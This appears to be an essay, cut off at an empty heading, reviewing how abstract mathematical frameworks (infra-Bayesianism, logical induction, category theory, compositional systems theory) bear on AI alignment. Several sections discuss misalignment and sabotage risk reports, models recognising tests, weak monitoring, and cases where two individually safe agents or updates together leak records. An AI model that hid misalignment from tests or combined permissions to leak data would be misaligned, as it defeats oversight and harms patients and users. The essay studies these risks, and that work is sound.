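# What highly abstract mathematical frameworks have produced for AI alignment

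## The frameworks and what would count as a usable result

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people who build and use it intend. One difficulty is that engineers train a system against something they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they want. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a content recommender whose designers want it to benefit users but score it by how much time users spend on the platform. Material that leaves people angry or addicted then scores well because it holds their attention. Training can also go wrong when the measurement is sound. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a model that does well on its training objective but acts unsafely in a different setting.

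Agent foundations is the attempt to describe agents mathematically before, or independently of, building very powerful ones. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair, a researcher in the field, names two precedents to follow, Newton's *Principia* and the Church–Turing thesis. The *Principia* let people answer questions about moving bodies. The Church–Turing thesis equates what any step-by-step procedure can do with what a simple idealised machine can compute, which let people find the limits of computing. Altair would like to be able to determine whether a machine-learning system contains an agent, which nobody can yet do in a principled way. A thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine pursues checkmate and a person pursues projects for decades, but, as Levine points out, there is no agreed definition of what increases along that scale.

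Alignment researchers devised some of the frameworks below for this purpose. Others came from economics, systems theory, statistics and physics.

### Categories and composition

Several of the frameworks use category theory, which studies objects, arrows between them and the ways arrows combine. A railway, for example, forms a category whose objects are stations and whose arrows are journeys. A journey from Leeds to York followed by one from York to Durham is a journey from Leeds to Durham. There are only two other rules. When three journeys are combined in order, it doesn't matter which adjoining pair is combined first, and each station has a trivial journey of staying put, which changes nothing when it comes before or after another. Theorems that rely only on these rules also hold for functions between sets, programs that pass data to one another, and anything else that obeys the rules.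 This generality is the subject's attraction, but also a reason for suspicion, because describing something as a category doesn't by itself solve a practical problem.

A description is compositional when facts about a whole follow from facts about its parts and how they join. For example, the length of a train journey from Leeds to Durham via York is compositional because it is the sum of the lengths of the two legs. The journey's duration is also compositional if the description includes the wait at York, which is a fact about how the legs join. Being the quickest route is not compositional, because the fastest train to York followed by the fastest train onward may still be slower than a route that avoids York.

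Games are worse than railways in this respect. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets one more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. One person choosing for both would have cooperated. In *Compositional Game Theory*, Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) call these emergent effects and say they make the existence of a compositional theory of games "somewhat surprising". Libkind and Myers (2025) give a similar caution about systems in general in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. They use the term "compositionality theorem" for a method of deriving facts about a composite system from its components and the process that connects them. But they add that the components often determine only some of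 the behaviour of the whole, and the researcher then has to study the difference.

### Learners, regret and non-realizability

The other terms that matter here come from learning theory. For example, a commuter might pick one of several routes each morning and see how long it takes. The commuter is a learner, and learning theorists call this kind of repeated choice a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. If the commuter assumes that each route has a fixed but unknown average time, then each way of assigning an average to every route is a hypothesis, and the set of all these hypotheses is the hypothesis class.

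Regret is the number of minutes the commuter loses, over the whole period, compared with someone who knew the true averages from the first day and always took the best route. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, write it as

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $V^*$ is the value per round of the best choice for someone who knows the true hypothesis, and the last term is the total reward that the learner can expect. No learner has zero regret, since finding out costs something. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than $T$. If it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, a loss of 10 units over the first 100 rounds becomes a loss of 100 units over 10,000, and the average loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Such a guarantee means little until one knows the benchmark, because a learner can have low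 regret either by doing well or by competing with something modest.

It also usually assumes that the truth is in the hypothesis class. When it is not, the problem is non-realizable. Brittany Gelb uses coin flips in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) to show how much this can matter. A predictor assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely. Laplace's rule then gives the chance of heads on the next flip as $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. If the coin really has a fixed bias, the prediction converges to it. If the flips strictly alternate, the prediction settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable approximation. If the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the prediction never settles, and each spell of being wrong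 lasts longer than the one before. After seven flips the predictor has seen five heads and gives heads a chance of 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. After fifteen flips it favours tails, just before sixteen heads in a row.

Learners that face other learners run into this almost automatically. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may fall outside it, and then at least one player faces an opponent that their hypotheses leave out. Finding a natural, general class that contains its own good learners is called the "grain of truth" problem, and it is still open.

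Gelb also argues that we should expect non-realizability because an agent cannot hold an exact model of a world more complex than itself, and a world that includes the agent is more complex than the agent. A reader objected in the comments on Gelb's essay that learning a hypothesis does not always require simulating it. For example, one rule might label a network of acquaintances with the size of the largest group who all know each other, and another with the size of the largest group of mutual strangers. Both labels are intractable to compute for large networks, yet a learner can tell which rule applies by asking for the label of one network where everybody knows everybody. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no class which people can write down and a machine can feasibly learn is likely to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right for an agent operating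 in the real world, but the objection still narrows Gelb's claim, since a class can be easy to learn even when its members are hard to compute.

### The programmes

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor) introduced infra-Bayesianism in August 2020, in a series of posts that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. It is a theory of learning and decision for the non-realizable case, in which a hypothesis may describe the environment only in part. The commuter might believe that the train takes between 30 and 40 minutes on average without assigning probabilities within that range, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Formally, such a hypothesis is represented by a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the learner judges each policy by its worst case over that set.

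Logical induction is an older framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published it in *Logical Induction* (2016). Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain it through a stock market in which a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any trader with limited computing time and limited tolerance for risk from making unlimited profits. Scott Garrabrant later developed finite factored sets, a method for inferring from statistical data which variables come earlier in time, in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). The method starts from a set of possible outcomes and looks for ways to split it into independent factors,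 as the 36 results of rolling two dice split into a result for each die.

The natural abstractions programme, which John Wentworth began around 2020, rests on the conjecture that different minds facing the same world will settle on many of the same concepts. Its current form is *Natural Latents* (2025), in which Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions under which one agent can translate its internal variables into another's.

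Three of the programmes apply category theory. Neil Ghani, Jules Hedges, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn proposed open games in 2016 as a foundation for economic game theory. An open game is a piece of a game with inputs and outputs. A player observes something, makes a move, and gets a payoff back from whatever comes next. The underlying structure is a lens, a pair of maps in which one carries information forward and the other carries feedback backward. Hedges coined the name categorical cybernetics in 2019 for a wider field that, according to CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*, applies category theory to the control of complex systems. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) gave the field a formal basis that covers both games and neural networks, whose layers also pass signals forward and corrections back.

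Compositional systems theory has a longer history, including an influential 1997 paper by Katis, Sabadini and Walters. It treats a system as something that interacts with the world only through an interface, and studies how systems connect through their interfaces. Libkind and Myers also describe how systems compare, for instance when one simulates another or is a coarser description of it. They call the combined framework the double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS.

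Singular learning theory and computational mechanics began outside both alignment and category theory. Sumio Watanabe has worked for more than two decades on singular learning theory, which concerns generalisation, or how well a system such as a neural network performs on data it did not train on. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) acknowledges that most of the theory's results apply to an idealised Bayesian learner and not to the gradient-based training that engineers use. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young started computational mechanics in 1989 by asking what an observer must remember of a process's past to predict its future. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) applied that question to trained neural networks with the architecture used in language models.

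### Four products and three degrees of use

Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, acknowledges in *Our research agenda* that its problems lack well-defined success criteria because the field has not yet settled its basic concepts. Readers therefore need their own standard for judging the work. A reasonable one is whether it has produced a theorem, algorithm, prediction or clarified concept that helps someone build, train, test or reason about an AI system.

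For a theorem, take the result that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s about choices between lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose a person can compare any two lotteries, has no cycles of preference, does not reverse a preference abruptly when the probabilities shift slightly, and does not change a preference when both lotteries are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Then there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the person weakly prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ exactly when

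$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \ \ge\ \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

None of the four conditions mentions maximising anything, yet the person behaves like a maximiser of expected utility.

Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 method for finding the shortest path through a network is an algorithm in the full sense because it returns the route in a reasonable time, whereas a traveller could not find the route from a proof that only showed it exists.

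Erwin Schrödinger argued in the 1940s that the hereditary material must be an "aperiodic crystal", an ordered structure whose pattern does not repeat. A commenter on Altair's essay *Agent foundations* cites this prediction in defence of armchair theory. The example is fair because chemists could have found that the prediction was wrong.

Altair's favourite precedent is a clarification. Before 1936, mathematicians spoke of "effective procedures" without a definition exact enough to prove that a problem had no such procedure. Alan Turing supplied that definition and used it to prove that some problems have none. Clarification is the easiest of the four to claim without achieving it, since a new vocabulary can feel like understanding to someone who has just learned it.

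Results can also be internal or external. An internal result concerns the framework itself. For example, Capucci and colleagues prove that their operation for giving a process adjustable parameters is what category theorists call a monad, which means, among other things, that applying it twice can be reduced in a consistent way to applying it once. A framework needs such results to be sound, but this one doesn't answer a question engineers already had. An external result answers a question that people could have asked before the framework existed, such as the economist's question of when it is legitimate to model a person as a maximiser. The failure to avoid is relabelling, which restates known facts in new terms without producing any new consequence in the old ones.

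A result can also be judged by who uses it. Use by the framework's own authors counts least, since they would be expected to use it. Use by other theorists counts for more, provided they build on the result and don't just mention it. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) has a paragraph on open games, and nLab, a wiki for category theorists, has an entry of a few lines on infra-Bayesianism, but these show only that outsiders have noticed the frameworks. Use by people who build or evaluate AI systems counts most, and abstract theory competes there with cruder tools. Evaluators already track how capable AI agents are by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which an agent succeeds about half the time. Levine observes that this measure works without any account of what a goal or a belief is.

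There are roughly three views on whether the frameworks can meet this standard. Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), and Altair hold that a theory of agents has to come first, because without one nobody can be confident that findings about today's systems will carry over to more powerful ones. Category theorists such as Hedges, Libkind and Myers hold that all complex systems need a shared mathematics of how parts combine, so that people can design and analyse them piece by piece. Sceptics answer that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, that only experiments can show which mathematics does, and that much of this work gives new names to what was already known.

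## The case for working out a theory of agents first

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the most developed version of the view that a theory of agents has to come first. It aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and infra-Bayesianism is one part of it. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) reduces the case for the agenda to three premises: experiments alone cannot assure anyone that a very capable AI system is safe, that assurance has to come from a mathematical theory, and the best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning, in which a learner acts, receives rewards and adjusts what it does. adamShimi thought the first premise was "almost a consensus" among alignment researchers, while the second was "a major source of disagreement".

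### Are experiments enough?

Kosoy worries in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the results of testing an AI system may not carry over to new domains, larger scales or different algorithms. Failure could also be irreversible. An engineer who tests a bridge to destruction can build another, but adamShimi points out that some failures of a powerful AI might leave nobody able to try again.

AI developers now publish their empirical case in some detail, so readers can see how far it reaches. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's Claude models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. It claims that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment staff know about should do little harm, that severe misalignment pervading a model without anyone noticing is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remains.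 Anthropic bases the claim about unnoticed misalignment on its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, a look at how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It lists as limitations that a model's capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than staff believe.

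METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of that argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models could not yet do very much, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly lightweight and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither.

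METR had reached its earlier verdicts in much the same way. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low, based on experience with previous models and the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed again, but found several of the supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use free of major incidents. The reassurance came largely from the fact that the models were not capable enough to do great harm and had not done any yet. This doesn't help much with the next model, because models become more capable of harm as they improve, and nobody can observe a model's record in public use until it is already in use.

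People who have no stake in agent foundations describe the same gap. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits each fall short. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

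This is good evidence that today's experiments are not enough, but much weaker evidence that mathematics would fill the gap. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Better monitoring would fix that without a theorem. Cotra wants the evidence about risk to be more open. One can accept everything in METR's reviews and conclude that AI companies need more and better experiments, and outsiders with fuller access to them.

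### What a theorem would add

Kosoy looks to cryptography for a better kind of assurance. Cryptographers often prove that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. The scheme may still fail, but the proof replaces many separate worries with an assumption that people can examine. Kosoy wants mathematical models in which someone can prove that an AI design is aligned, or at least state a rigorous and well-supported conjecture that it is. People would still have to check that the assumptions hold for the real system, because, as Kosoy notes, a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is their birthday.

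Learning theory already has roughly the kind of theorem that a theory of agents would need. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if a Bayesian learner gives the true environment any probability above zero, its predictions will eventually match what happens. No finite number of tests could establish this for every environment the learner considers possible. But the theorem assumes that the true environment is one of them, and a footnote in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds that the predictions become accurate only for the policy the learner actually follows. The learner may remain wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, which is a serious gap if those other actions are dangerous.

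Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It revises the weights as observations come in, then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Kosoy uses AIXI to identify the problems that a better theory needs to fix.

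One defect of AIXI is that it does well on average over all the worlds it considers but isn't guaranteed to do well in the world it is in. Such a guarantee is hard to provide. Suppose there are two buttons, one of which leads permanently to a good outcome and the other to a bad one, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Its first press can't be undone, so no learner can have low regret in both possible worlds. Theorists usually avoid such traps by assuming that every mistake can be undone, but that assumption is unsuitable when the concern is an irreversible catastrophe. One of Kosoy's proposals is to start the learner with actions that people already know to be safe, let it use them to discover more safe actions, and compare it with the best policy it could have discovered this way. Even then, Kosoy expects that the learner could identify new safe actions only approximately.

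Learning can also be extremely slow even where there are no traps. Suppose an environment gives a reward only after the learner has typed the right string of 20 zeros and ones. The learner is missing only 20 bits of information, but there are about a million possible strings, so it would need half a million attempts on average, or ten million key presses. So no general theorem can guarantee that a learner's losses stay modest whenever its environment is simple to describe and easy to move around in. Reinforcement-learning theorists knew about both traps and slow learning before Kosoy wrote about them. Kosoy's agenda adds the requirement that a theory of safe agents deal with these problems rather than assume them away.

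AIXI is also limited in the goals and beliefs it can have. Its goals refer only to its own observations, so it can have the goal of seeing reports that fewer people have malaria, but not the goal of fewer people having malaria. Its hypotheses are also about its own inputs, whereas a physicist looks for simple laws of particles and fields and would make no progress by looking for simple laws of the colours that fall on one person's retina. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Kosoy traced this to the standard picture of an agent, which includes an input channel and an output channel but no physical world. Finally, AIXI describes an ideal agent and doesn't help us recognise an imperfect one. Kosoy wants a theory that does, partly because an AI learning people's values has to treat them as agents, and partly because training might produce an agent by accident.

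These repairs are meant to lead to a design that Kosoy calls Physicalist Superimitation, which is still a hypothesis about what might work. An AI built to this design would identify its user as an agent in the physical world, work out what that agent values, and act on those values.

Kosoy argues that the theory should be about agents, even though many AI systems are not agents, because the dangerous systems are the ones that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to pursue goals people don't share. An AI able to protect people from such systems would have to be an agent too. Kosoy then argues that any aspect of agency people do not understand creates a dilemma. An AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect anyone, while an AI that has it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers are likely to miss it if they leave anything unaccounted for.

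The weak point is the claim that the target is small. Nobody has a theory of today's language models, but evhub thinks most of them are pretty well aligned. If that is right, developers have come close to the target without understanding what they were doing. Kosoy could reply that these models are not yet agents of the dangerous sort. METR's reviews are consistent with that reply, since the reviewers attribute the low risk mainly to limited capabilities. But then the dilemma is a prediction about future systems that experience has not confirmed.

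Some people also doubt that the theorems exist. adamShimi gives the alignment researcher Rohin Shah as an example, though most such sceptics agree that the theorems would be welcome. One reason for doubt is that a theorem needs an exact statement of what the user wants and of how the system learns. A neural network trained on a large part of the internet may not satisfy a statement simple enough to prove things about, and a statement that describes the network accurately may not yield any theorems.

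Kosoy's priorities do not resolve this doubt. Kosoy thinks it plausible that transformers, the networks behind current language models, already learn in roughly the way the theory is meant to describe. A rigorous theory of deep learning would therefore be one route to the goal, and it would connect the mathematics to systems that people use. Kosoy nevertheless gives it low priority, because academics already work on it and because a breakthrough might make AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe. These are respectable reasons, but they mean that the agenda relies largely on others for the theory of deep learning it needs to be useful for present systems.

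### Rockets, chess and steam engines

In 2023 Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would arrive in time, because most of the work remained. People who favor working out the theory first expect a long period without applications, and they often explain why with a story about rockets.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2018, is set in an imaginary world where people want to reach the Moon and have powerful rockets, but have neither calculus nor a theory of gravity. One researcher spends her time asking how fast a cannonball would have to fly to circle the Earth forever, and a critic objects that nobody is planning to travel by cannonball. She answers that anyone who can't solve the cannonball problem is too confused to aim a rocket, and that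 a bigger rocket won't help.

With Newton's theory the cannonball problem takes one line. Ignoring air resistance, a ball just above the ground stays in orbit if its speed is

$$v = \sqrt{gR},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of a falling body and $R$ is the radius of the Earth. With $g = 9.8$ metres per second squared and $R = 6.4$ million metres, that is about 7.9 kilometres per second. People had measured both quantities by the end of the seventeenth century, without leaving the ground, and nothing reached orbit until 1957. This is the kind of extrapolation that Kosoy hopes for, from what people can safely measure to what nobody has yet tried. It also shows that 270 years without a spacecraft were no mark against the *Principia*.

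But Newton's theory had evidence behind it throughout those 270 years. Newton could start from Kepler's laws, which Kepler had drawn from decades of observations of the planets. Edmond Halley then used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around 1758, and it did. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet must be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the spot. When Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation in 1903, people working on rockets had no need to question the theory of gravity. The theory of agents has no comparable laws drawn from observation to start from, and no prediction from it has yet been confirmed as Halley's was.

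Yudkowsky sets the dialogue before Newton, so its characters have no confirmed theory either. This answers the objection that rocket engineers had it easier, but it raises another problem. Researchers without a confirmed theory may be on the right track, as Newton was, or on the wrong one, like Descartes, who explained the motions of the planets by whirlpools in an invisible fluid. His theory was ambitious and elegant, and many French scientists held on to it for decades after the *Principia*. The rocket story shows how much a theory of agents would be worth if there is one to find and present researchers are on course to find it, but it can't settle whether either condition is true.

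Chess is a more encouraging precedent. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly, by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. No machine could do that, but programmers spent the next decades reducing the computation the search required, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with a descendant of Shannon's method. Theorists of agents would like to take the same route and first say how they would build an aligned AI with unlimited computing power, because anyone who can't do that lacks more than computing power. However, Shannon already knew what counts as winning at chess, while a large part of what the theorists are looking for is a definition of what counts as aligned.

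Kosoy also draws a comparison with engines, whose design is easier to think about, even informally, with the concepts of heat, work, temperature and entropy. That is no doubt true, but the engines came before the theory. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and engineers spent more than a century building and improving such engines before Sadi Carnot published his theory of them in 1824. Carnot developed it by thinking about machines that already worked. Someone who took this example seriously might spend more time studying trained networks than Kosoy proposes to. The best reply is the one about bridges, that engineers can usually build another boiler if one bursts but may not get a second attempt at advanced AI.

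These precedents give little reason to expect a theory in time. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and a number of researchers and industry leaders want AI development overall to slow down soon. But unless something also speeds up work on the theory, waiting even the 47 years that separated Shannon's paper from Deep Blue's victory would require a far longer delay than a company is likely to choose.

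### If proofs become cheap

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to read all of it to know that it was sound. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

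Bernhard Riemann had, however, supplied the statement, so for 167 years everyone agreed on exactly what there was to prove. Agent foundations has precise statements for only some of its problems, as the list in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows. One of the well-posed problems concerns Solomonoff induction, the part of AIXI that makes predictions. Solomonoff induction can learn the regular part of a sequence even if the rest follows no program. For example, if every second digit is zero and the others are uncomputable, it learns to predict the zeros. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved this, and asked whether something similar holds when the regular part is itself random, as it would be if every second digit came from a biased coin. An AI system could start on that question today, but not on Kosoy's request for a "frugal" language, one rich enough to describe the real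 world and simple enough that an agent can plan in it, because there is not yet a statement to prove. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian logic is somewhere in between, since its first-order version has a complete definition but its more useful higher-order version does not.

If AI makes proofs easy, the main difficulty will be choosing the right definitions. That might help Kosoy's agenda, which consists largely of attempts to find them. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that the agenda had many "shovel-ready" problems that people could work on in parallel, and planned to speed it up by recruiting more researchers. AI provers would do some of that work without new recruits.

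Machines would also make it quicker to find out that a definition is bad. Suppose someone defines an agent as anything whose behaviour maximises some utility function. As Kosoy points out, one can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what a system does, so the definition includes every system. That flaw is easy to spot, but others take months to find, and a machine that could return a counterexample within a day would save researchers much of that time. Machines could also look for proofs that different definitions are equivalent. A major reason to trust Turing's account of computation is that Alonzo Church had given one that looked quite different, and Turing proved that the two pick out the same functions. If several independent definitions of an agent also turned out to be equivalent, that would be evidence that they had captured a real concept.

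The opposing argument is that an automated prover works on whatever can be stated exactly, and in a young framework those statements are mostly about the framework itself. Kosoy's summary of infra-Bayesianism's achievements by 2023 includes topological, information-theoretic and category-theoretic properties of its central objects. A machine could extend that list indefinitely. When a proof took a mathematician six months, it was at least a sign that somebody thought the theorem was worth that time, but proofs will soon stop being such a sign because machines will produce them with much less effort.

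A proof checker also cannot tell whether a theorem matters. Kosoy has more recently studied a kind of learning in which the learner may give several answers at once and counts as correct if at least one is right and none is predictably wrong. Without that last condition, a learner could list every possible answer every time and never make a mistake, and Lean would still verify any number of theorems about how well it does. A person has to recognize what the condition is for. Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal with Kosoy on its senior editorial board, pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of their reviews with each paper. Spending money on review is sensible if the supply of theorems is about to grow faster than people's capacity to judge them.

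Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different problems. Easier proofs should help a great deal with questions like Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's, which people outside the agenda can understand and might want answered. They do little for the search for a frugal language, and they make a long list of theorems weaker evidence of progress than it used to be.

AI systems may also learn to propose good definitions, but those would be harder to rely on than proofs. Once Lean has checked a proof, people can use it safely even if they don't trust the AI that wrote it. No such check exists for a definition of "aligned". If the definition were subtly wrong, a system built on it could be dangerous even if every theorem about the definition were correct.

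## The case for a shared mathematics of how systems combine

Category theorists who work on AI safety start from a more practical problem than how to define an agent. An AI system will usually be one part of something larger. Software that runs a national electricity grid, for example, would have to deal with generators, other software, a market where companies bid to supply power, and the people who use it. Engineers describe the flow of power with differential equations, and the control software as a machine that moves from one state to the next. Economists describe the bidding as a game. Each description may be good, but there is no standard way to combine them and check whether the whole grid is safe.

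ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, is trying to change this through its Safeguarded AI programme. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, argued in *Safeguarded AI* that AI agents now write software much faster than people can verify it, and that the same gap will soon open in science and engineering. Specialised modelling languages already exist, but committing to any one of them would limit what people could verify. The programme is therefore seeking a common language in which people can express and combine the specialised ones. It is trying to base this language on category theory, because circuits, Petri nets and many other notations all consist of objects related by rules.

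Such a language would be much more useful if engineers could also use it to derive guarantees about a whole system from guarantees about its parts. Otherwise they have to check every combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the combinations for AI agents that update their own memory, instructions and tools as they work. If each of these three components has ten possible states, there are 1,300 combinations of states from two or more components. With a hundred states each, there are over a million, and adding one more state to one component creates another 10,200. If the safety of the parts guaranteed the safety of the whole, engineers could instead check those 300 individual states and how they connect.

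In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), John Baez, a mathematician who helped develop applied category theory, justifies its use by saying that software built on general abstract mathematics is both more flexible and easier to verify formally. He also mentions that ARIA largely funds the UK branch of Topos Institute, which researches this kind of mathematics. Some of the strongest advocates therefore do work that depends on the argument being right, though that doesn't make it wrong.

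### The comparison with databases

ARIA's favourite precedent is the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd, a computer scientist at IBM, published in 1970. Before then, anyone who wrote a program to use a database had to know how the data was stored. Suppose a hospital keeps each patient's prescriptions under the patient's name. A program to find everyone who takes warfarin goes through the patients one by one and checks each one's prescriptions. If the hospital reorganises its files to list patients under drugs, the program stops working, although nobody's prescription has changed.

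Codd's *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (1970) pointed out that programs relying on a file's stored order were likely to fail if that order changed, and that all the well-known systems on the market made this mistake easy. According to IBM's *The relational database*, specialists often had to write an entire program to retrieve one piece of data, on computers that cost hundreds of dollars a minute to run.

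Codd proposed that users should see only tables and a few operations on them. One operation, the join, matches rows that share a value. The hospital can join its table of patients to its table of prescriptions by patient number, keep the rows that mention warfarin, and then keep only the names. Users describe the rows they want and the software works out how to fetch them, so the hospital can rearrange its storage without anyone rewriting a query. Because every operation produces a table that the next one can use, a few operations are enough to answer questions that nobody had in mind when they set up the database. SQL, the language that grew out of this work, let millions of people benefit from Codd's mathematics without learning it.

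An equivalent for models of the world would also have to handle uncertainty. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals that opened the theoretical part of the programme, describes Codd's model as perfectly suited to "deterministic data". A table can record that a patient takes warfarin, but a model of an epidemic has to allow for chance and for unknowns that nobody can assign a probability to. ARIA suggests credal sets, which infra-Bayesianism also uses, as an "elegant baseline" for handling the two together.

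The language should cover differential equations, random processes, open games and programs that include large language models. Users should be able to describe a system that switches between modes, run side by side two systems that must agree where they meet, or let one system's output set another's parameters. They should also be able to state that a simple model is a sound approximation of a detailed one, and attach a proof that a controller meets its specification. ARIA also wants a small change to one component to require only a small change to the proofs about the whole. This requirement comes closest to what Codd achieved, since it would let people alter one part of a system without redoing everything that depends on it.

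The comparison with Codd shows that abstract mathematics can help engineers. He used set theory and logic, which mathematicians had known for decades, and his work changed an industry. But he was solving a problem that programmers already had, and anyone could see whether a query had returned the right names. It is harder to tell whether a model of an epidemic or a power grid is right. Also, two safe systems can form an unsafe one when joined, whereas joining two tables always produces another table.

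### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Suppose a clinic uses two AI agents. One can read patients' records but can't contact anyone outside the clinic. The other can email anyone but can't see the records. Neither agent can leak a record on its own, but if the clinic connects them, together they can leak every record.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a proof with the same structure. Let $u_1$ be the ability to read records, $u_2$ the ability to send email, and $f$ the forbidden ability to leak a record. There is one rule, that anyone with both $u_1$ and $u_2$ also has $f$. Write $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ for everything that can be reached from a set of abilities $A$ by applying the rule. Then

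$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

The forbidden ability appears only when the agents combine, so finding each agent safe in isolation doesn't show that the pair is safe. Testing each agent more carefully wouldn't help, because neither has a fault on its own.

Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old. Security engineers have spent decades dealing with people who gain a forbidden power by combining permitted ones. Spera examined 900 recorded runs of AI agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one ability at once. The problem requires such steps, but the figure doesn't show how often they lead to harm. Spera works for a company that has a provisional patent on the paper's methods, which is another reason to treat its practical claims with some care.

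Zhang and colleagues looked for cases in which updates that are safe separately make an AI agent unsafe when combined. They took an agent built on the language model Qwen3-32B and used established methods, not designed to cause harm, to update its memory, instructions, skills and tools. They kept only the cases in which the original agent was safe and each update was both safe and useful on its own, then applied two updates together. In 43 cases the agent did something unsafe that it hadn't done with either update alone. To illustrate the problem, they describe one update that adds Bob to a group of authorised people and another that adds an account to the list of those the group may use. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

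The failure rate ranged from 22 of 157 eligible cases in a set of banking tasks to 19 of 1,243 in a broader benchmark, so the experiment doesn't give a general rate. It does show that checking updates in pairs isn't enough, because in 18 further cases every update and every pair was safe, but the agent failed with all three.

These failures rule out the simplest version of the category theorists' hope, that engineers could guarantee the safety of the whole just by certifying the parts. They also increase the need for a better version, since nobody can test a million combinations.

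### When a guarantee carries over

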